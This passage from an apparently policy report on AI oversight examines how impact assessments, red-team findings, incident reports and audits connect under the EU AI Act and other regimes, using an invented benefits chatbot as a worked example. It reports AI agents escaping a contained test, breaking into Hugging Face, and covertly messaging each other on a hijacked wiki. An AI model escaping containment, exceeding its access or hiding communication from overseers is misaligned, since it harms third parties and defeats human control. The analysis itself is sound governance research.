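The exemption for research is also incomplete, because it doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes a test that was meant to be contained and affects real systems. The Act defines real-world testing as something a developer does deliberately to gather data, so an accidental escape fits the definition poorly. But it would be strange for the Act to cover a planned trial on a company's servers and not an unplanned attack on them.

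*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover even models that never leave the company. The Act's preamble gives this view some support, because it excludes models used for purely internal processes only if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

The harm may still fall outside the Act's definition of a serious incident. Nobody died, and Hugging Face replaced its stolen credentials and repaired its systems. A lawyer would have to argue that the break-in seriously harmed property or breached obligations that protect rights, such as those on personal data. The Code covers the break-in more clearly, because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on about 20 July, so the deadline would have fallen around 25 July.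 But the Code only explains how to comply with the Act and can't widen the Act's definition.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, Lawfare, October 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. That seems right, because much depends on details that could easily have been different. If the unreleased model had been the only one involved, Küsters's argument would be much stronger. If OpenAI had stopped the agents after they got online but before they broke into anything, there would have been no harm and so no serious incident. For the same reason, the Act probably didn't require OpenAI to report the agents' first escape in May, when a warning would have been most useful.

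A second OpenAI incident caused no obvious damage. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki and spent two months passing messages to one another in roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and has also filed a report with the Commission, which won't say when the report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or did measurable harm, so it isn't clear which deadline applied, if any.

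### What the Commission did next

The Commission can investigate without settling these arguments first. In August 2026 it used its new powers for the first time, demanding information from leading developers about security, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). One topic was whether the companies run their models in environments the models can't escape.

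Uuk reports that by late November the Commission was also asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment in response.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations of both companies could open in December or January. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This would be a different charge from failing to report, and it may be easier to bring because Article 55 covers systemic risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The companies could still rely on the research exemption.

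The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so it rises with turnover above €500 million. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, whatever the company's turnover.

### What the public learns from a report

Article 55 requires developers to report "without undue delay", but the date of OpenAI's report on the wiki is missing, so outsiders can tell very little so far about whether OpenAI complied. A Commission spokesperson said that reports must be precise about planned remedies and are "not just a tick-box", but readers can't check whether OpenAI's report meets that standard without seeing it.

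Under the Code, a report to the AI Office covers the chain of events, the harm, the model involved, the developer's response and an analysis of the root cause. It also includes any related near misses the developer found in its monitoring. The Act's confidentiality rules protect trade secrets and other sensitive information, and neither the Act nor the Code requires anyone to publish the report. According to GovAI, the EU also doesn't require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. Most of what the public knows about the Hugging Face attack comes from the two companies and the outside investigators OpenAI gave access to.

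The Act requires more disclosure about assessments. Under the 2024 text, a public body registering its use of a high-risk system must include a summary of its fundamental rights impact assessment and a link to the developer's entry for the same system. Readers will be able to compare the summary with the developer's entry, as they can compare Canada's assessments with peer reviews. But entries on law enforcement, migration and border control go into a part of the database that only authorities can see. A European equivalent of Canada's visa triage system would therefore be harder for the public to examine than the Canadian one.

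The Code also requires developers to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, with sensitive details removed if they choose, but only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A summary could show whether a developer had predicted a type of failure, but readers would need a public account of a particular incident to connect the two.

Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) lets the EU share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. Under such an agreement, a US regulator could eventually read what OpenAI told the EU about an attack by an American company's agents, even though the public in the US and Europe could not.

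## How one tool's results reach the others

The EU's AI Act does more than the other seven cases to make organisations use one tool's results in another. The table marks each link as required by a law or binding policy, voluntary, absent, or unknown because the public evidence is inconclusive. "In part" means the rule or practice covers only some of the results.

| Case | Assessment to test plan | Test finding to fix or revised assessment | Incident to new tests and revised assessment | All three to the public record |
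|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON | Absent in 2023; by choice in 2024, using a model card | Unknown in 2023; by choice in 2024 | Absent | By choice, in part |
| Canada's visa triage | Required in part | Unknown | Absent | Required in part |
| US federal inventory | Absent | Unknown | Absent | Required in part |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Unknown | By choice | By choice, in part | By choice, in part |
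| Public incident databases | Absent | Absent | Unknown | By choice, in part |
| Safety tests that caused incidents in 2026 | Unknown | By choice, sometimes late | By choice | By choice, in part |
| California's SB 53 | By choice | Required, on terms the developer sets | By choice | Required in part |
| EU AI Act | Required | Required | Required in part | Required in part |

The EU row describes the law as written, including high-risk rules that the EU has postponed and a code that developers can decline to sign. The two "absent" marks for the incident databases aren't faults, because the databases exist to collect incidents. For SB 53, "by choice" means the law leaves the decision to the developer.

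### The pattern across the cases

When people fix a problem found in testing, usually no rule requires them to. In Amsterdam, at DEF CON in 2024 and after the 2026 incidents, whoever had the results also controlled the system or its documentation, and could act without persuading another organisation. Even then, they didn't always act quickly. For example, OpenAI's staff saw an alert in June and let the test continue.

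The link from an assessment to a test plan is easier to leave out because testers can work without an assessment. They can use a standard list of attacks or metrics and still get results. If nobody tested for a risk the assessors listed, only someone who compares the assessment with the test plan will notice.

Rules are weakest on what should happen after an incident. Only the EU requires a developer to reassess the risk, and it doesn't require a new test every time. The victims and witnesses are usually outside the company that runs the tests. The UK AI Security Institute was an exception because the incident happened in its own test. Amsterdam's officials learned from harm elsewhere, but only after a scandal brought down a government.

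All eight cases make some information public, but none combines the assessment, test results and incidents for the same system. Governments seem most willing to publish what organisations write before anything goes wrong. Canada publishes the assessment but not the bias tests, and California publishes safety frameworks but not incident reports.

### Why links break

Often one organisation has information that another needs. Hugging Face knew about the attack but not whose model was responsible, while OpenAI had the logs but didn't know about the attack. A rule that names who should receive a result can help only if the person holding the result can identify the recipient.

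Differing definitions also make it hard to match results across tools. A tester reports a "flaw", an assessment lists "impacts", and a law covers "serious incidents". The first escape by OpenAI's agents was probably a control incident under the federal practices but not an incident under the OECD's definition, so a database using the first definition could correctly include it while one using the second correctly left it out.

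Thresholds save work by excluding minor events and uses, but people often have to apply them before anyone has investigated the event or use. The US high-impact label and California's definition of a deception incident are two examples.

Private contracts, like the confidentiality rules in California and the EU, can keep information from the people who need it, even when everyone knows who they are. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024) warns that nondisclosure agreements can stop red-teamers from sharing what they found, which limits how far their work can inform other kinds of oversight. A company could address this without publishing everything by showing a regulator or an auditor the full result and giving the public a summary.

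Sometimes information reaches the right people, but they don't have to act on it. For example, the people who received the objection from Amsterdam's Participation Council had to weigh it but not act on it. This may be the most important of the five causes, because fixing the others only makes more people aware of a problem. Recipients could be required to act even if they disagree, by choosing a fix, a revised assessment or a written refusal by a fixed date.

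### What happens to findings inside companies

A red-teaming finding can go unused even within the company that produced it. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China, at technology companies, universities and government projects, who red-team generative AI or work closely with people who do. Eleven described red teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four described it starting just before release. By then, fixing a problem in the basic design requires expensive rework and delays the launch.

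One tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise, the boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders (the blue team) win to avoid trouble later. Another team found a way to pause the sensors that fed an AI weather forecasting system. The defenders couldn't repair the flaw, which was in the system's architecture, and the managers ordered the attacks to stop. "They want the blue team to win," the tester said. Red teams were also often small and junior. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers.

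The interviews suggest that the link from assessment to testing is weak inside companies too. When Ren and colleagues asked testers whom they were trying to protect, the testers gave vague or narrow answers, such as teenagers or "only consumers" of a shopping platform. A good impact assessment would have identified the people who needed protection. Other testers worked from lists of banned words. An expert who tested a government chatbot received four to five thousand terms and tried to make the chatbot repeat them.

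Repairs may also go unchecked. A manager told testers not to reuse attacks already described online, assuming the engineers would have fixed the weaknesses behind them. Testers who follow that instruction don't find out whether those weaknesses were fixed.

Companies also tended to avoid telling regulators about problems, while university researchers were more willing to. An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the "second least" compliant in AI safety, because regulators would probably go after the worst offender.

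The sample was 17 people recruited through social networks and each other's contacts, so it can't show how common any of this is. More than half had been red-teaming for less than a year, and the lists of banned words partly reflect Chinese censorship. Still, testers in any country face pressure from launch deadlines and money already spent. None of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues surveyed stopped a release, which is at least consistent with these accounts.

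*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) proposes a process that would address several of these problems. A company would log each finding, rank it by risk, fix it, and check that the fix works without causing new problems. Red teaming would be one part of a wider programme of testing that continues while people use the system. The company would use what it knows about where people use the system to design tests of the model, and it would reassess the risks of the whole system when it found a weakness in the model.

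Majumdar and colleagues propose starting red teaming before design begins, by asking whether the problem needs AI. They would continue it until the company retires the system, when a record of its failures could help whoever builds the replacement. Starting earlier would make findings cheaper to act on, so managers would have less reason to resist them.

Majumdar and colleagues propose this approach but do not study companies that have tried it. They acknowledge that it takes a lot of coordination, and that methods from computer security may not transfer well to AI systems, whose behaviour is partly random. They also leave open who can overrule a boss who wants the defenders to win.

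### An invented example: a benefits chatbot

Suppose a city council buys a chatbot that a software firm built to tell residents which welfare benefits they can claim. The council worries most that the chatbot will wrongly tell people they don't qualify. This failure is easy to miss because those people may never apply, in which case the council's records will show no refusal.

The council finishes its impact assessment twelve weeks before launch. Risk 4 on its list of risks is that people with irregular earnings will wrongly be told "no". The council sends the list to the firm's testers, who have two weeks to plan at least one test for every risk or explain why they can't.

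The testers take 300 questions at random from past helpline calls by people with irregular earnings. The chatbot wrongly answers no to 12 of them, or 4%. A red-teamer then varies the questions and finds that the errors occur because the chatbot treats a person's best week as typical.

The testers send this finding, labelled "risk 4", to the firm's engineers and the council's head of benefits, who has ten working days to respond. The firm changes the chatbot so that it asks for three months of earnings. A second test of 300 new questions produces no wrong refusals, which puts the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate at about 1%. The head of benefits adds that figure to the assessment and approves the launch, on condition that every "no" comes with a phone number for a human adviser.

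**From incident to new tests and a revised assessment.** Eight weeks after launch, an advice charity reports that the chatbot told a home carer she earned too much to claim. Her employer pays her every two weeks, but the chatbot had counted each payment as one week's wages and so calculated her income as twice the real amount.

The council has three working days to send the firm the conversation and the version number. The firm searches the 12,400 conversations that people with irregular earnings have had since launch and finds the same mistake in 31 of them, or one in 400. A chatbot that fails that often has a 47% chance of answering 300 questions without a failure, so the clean test was too small to rule out this mistake, rather than carelessly done.

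The council switches off the chatbot's answers about earnings and contacts the 31 people. The firm corrects the calculation and warns the other councils that use it. Within 30 days, the testers add test cases for weekly, fortnightly, four-weekly and monthly pay, and the council adds pay intervals to the risks in its impact assessment.

The council keeps a single public web page for the chatbot. It shows each version of the assessment, the number of questions and failures in each test, and a short account of the incident that doesn't identify the carer.

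| Link | Record | Who receives it | Deadline | Decision it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment to test plan | Numbered list of risks and the people they affect | The firm's testers | Twelve weeks before launch; test plan two weeks later | What to test |
| Finding to fix or revised assessment | Finding with its risk number, then the retest results | The firm's engineers and the council's head of benefits | Response within ten working days; retest before launch | Whether to launch, and with what safeguards |
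| Incident to new tests and revised assessment | Conversation, version number and cause | The firm, the council's assessors and other councils | First notice in three working days; new tests and assessment in 30 days | Whether to switch off part of the chatbot, and whom to compensate |
| All three to the public record | One page with dated versions | Residents, charities, journalists and councillors | Launch day, then 14 days after each change | Whether to rely on the chatbot or question the council about it |

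The invented deadlines matter less than the risk number, the version number and the named recipients. Without a version number, the firm couldn't tell whether the carer's conversation came before or after its first fix. If the contract had let the firm keep its logs to itself and do nothing with them, the council would have helped one carer and missed the other 30 people. If the council had to act only on incidents that affected more than 100 people, it wouldn't have had to act on this one, which affected 31.

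### Who should maintain the links

A council can write most of these steps into its contract with the firm. Nobody has that kind of contract with a frontier developer on the public's behalf, so someone else has to make sure that the right people get the results and respond to them. The main candidates are the developer, a regulator and an independent auditor.

The developer can act fastest because it has the logs and the engineers and can pause a model within minutes. But it also wants to launch the model, and the pressures that Ren and colleagues describe come from inside the company.

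A regulator can demand answers and notice when several companies report small versions of the same problem, but it often lacks expertise. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to match the industry's pace, and they don't want so much power over AI concentrated in one institution. Some governments do better, though. Brundage and colleagues note that tests by British and American government institutes have found safety problems that developers fixed before release.

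One proposal is for private auditors to do most of the checking, under public supervision. An auditor would verify a developer's safety claims and compare its practices with laws, industry standards and the developer's own policies. It would see documents that the public can't, including internal risk assessments, incident reports and records of decisions, and it could interview staff. It could therefore follow a single risk from the assessment to the tests to the decision to launch, even if every document was confidential.

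Auditors would do some work on a schedule, but a major release or a serious incident would trigger a new review. An auditor's conclusion would lapse once the facts behind it changed. The company's board, relevant executives and, in some cases, regulators would get the full report. The public would get a summary, with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair.

Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels of assurance by how much the auditor takes on trust. At the lowest level, the auditor spends a few weeks on one system and accepts most of what the company says. Brundage and colleagues estimate that this costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000. At the second level, the auditor spends months checking evidence directly and might confirm, for example, that a company followed its own release rules. This might cost $1 million or more. They recommend that the leading developers adopt this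 level soon. The two highest levels are meant to catch deliberate deception. They could cost several million dollars a year, and neither was feasible as of January 2026.

An auditor at the second level might have noticed in June 2026 that OpenAI wasn't running its reasoning monitor on the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. The auditor might also have missed this, because these auditors examine only a sample of a company's systems and processes. A developer has little financial reason to buy such an audit just to avoid a fine in California, where the maximum for one violation is also $1 million.

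The harder problem is that auditors have a reason to please developers that choose and pay them. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings. They want a public body to supervise auditors, limits on how much income an auditor gets from one client, and research into other ways to fund audits. In 2024, NTIA heard similar worries, as well as concern that too few evaluators were both qualified and independent. Stricter independence rules would make that shortage worse, at least at first. Some contributors to the Brundage paper work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work from its proposals.

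The proposal also covers only companies that develop frontier AI, not those that use it, so it would exclude Canada's immigration department, Amsterdam and the imaginary council. Brundage and colleagues checked their list of risks against the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database. The list covered everything except incidents that didn't involve frontier AI, such as those with self-driving cars, and incidents without very significant harm, such as invented citations in a textbook. Many of the failures that ordinary people meet are in those two groups.

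Who should be responsible for a link probably depends on the link. The company should be responsible for turning findings into fixes, because nobody else can change the system quickly. A regulator is better placed to make sure that incidents lead to new tests, since it can hear from victims and competitors as well as the company. Auditors are most useful where a link depends on confidential documents. But an auditor who discovers that a company ignored a finding can only report it, so someone with the power to impose consequences has to read the report.

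### Do audits and assessments entrench the industry?

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the largest technology companies, argued in 2023 that audits and impact assessments could strengthen the industry they examine.

- Audits and assessments mostly regulate procedure. They require a company to inspect, document and disclose, but don't forbid anything, so a rich company can treat them as a cost of doing business.
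- Nobody has agreed on what counts as harm, so whoever runs the audit can choose the questions that threaten the company least. The EU's law on online platforms requires audits for risks to fundamental rights without defining them closely, and Deloitte offered to fill the gap with its own methods.
- The work falls on people with few resources. Outside researchers and affected communities have to find the harm, while companies decide who gets the data. In 2021 Meta disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on Facebook.
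- Attention to whether a system works properly can crowd out the question of whether anyone should use it. The institute quotes two critics who ask, "even if a system executes its task perfectly, would it be just?"

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute also objected in May 2023 that audits leave under-resourced third parties to police multibillion-dollar companies. The institute prefers bright-line rules, which ban or restrict particular uses outright, and inspections by a regulator for breaches of a clear standard. Its *Artificial Power*, published in June 2025, repeats the call for such rules and adds that the industry shouldn't be "grading its own homework".

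Amsterdam gives this objection some support, since the city later presented the Participation Council's involvement as a success without mentioning its advice to stop.

Brundage and colleagues use nearly the same phrase about homework, but to argue for auditors. Their best reply is that audits and strict rules need each other. If a law bans some use of AI, somebody has to check whether companies obey it, and much of the evidence will be inside the company. They state that auditing complements regulation rather than replacing it, and that it needs meaningful standards to check against. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* makes a related case for audits as a flexible form of shared regulation that leaves room for innovation, although its title shows that it also treats empty audits as a serious danger.

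Their answer about the burden is that professional auditors with a contractual right to see documents would be in a much stronger position than volunteers who have to test a chatbot from outside. But if the company pays those auditors, they may be compromised. AI Now's objection is strongest on the questions these audits don't cover. Brundage and colleagues leave broad social effects, such as changes to the economy, out of their audits, and an auditor who checks a company's safety claims isn't there to decide whether society needs the product.

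So the objection is a good reason not to accept audits in place of rules, but a weaker reason to oppose audits altogether. AI Now credits independent investigations by journalists and researchers with drawing attention to AI's harms. It also thinks requiring companies to disclose how they make decisions could achieve more than technical tests. Such a requirement is close to the organisation-wide audit that Brundage and colleagues want.

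### The cost of formal links

Another objection is that formal links would produce paperwork and slow learning. Ren and colleagues provide some evidence for this. Testers who had to cover a share of a keyword list had little room to look for anything else. Defenders who know the list in advance can prepare for exactly those attacks, so a good result shows that the listed problems are under control but reveals little about other problems.

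Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that when a measure becomes a target, people have an incentive to improve the measure instead of the safety it stands for. They also acknowledge that official standards often take years to change, while AI can change within months.

If the chatbot's red team recorded 200 separate failures and each one needed a two-hour form, the forms would take one person ten weeks. Worse, testers might start to ignore small problems to avoid the forms. But several failures usually share a cause. If the team grouped them by cause into 15 sets and filled in one form for each, the forms would take 30 hours, and the engineers would get a more useful list.

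Delay is a problem mainly when a repair has to wait for a document. The chatbot's mistake about fortnightly pay affected about four people a week. If the firm had left the chatbot running for 30 days while the council approved a new assessment, about 17 more people would have got wrong answers. A sensible rule would let the firm fix the problem at once and complete the record afterwards. Before launch, it makes sense to complete the record first, because waiting exposes nobody to the error.

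Missing links between the tools also cause delays. A rule could have required staff to send the first warning about OpenAI's agents to someone with the authority and duty to stop the test. Following it would have taken one short message and might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face.

The least burdensome rule would specify who receives a result and when they must respond, but leave the method of testing open. The response could be "no change", with a reason, because some findings don't justify a repair. Teams could abuse that option by reusing a stock reason, much as the US Justice Department explained 32 different classifications with the same sentence. Someone outside the team would therefore have to read a sample of the refusals and send back any that could apply equally well to another system.
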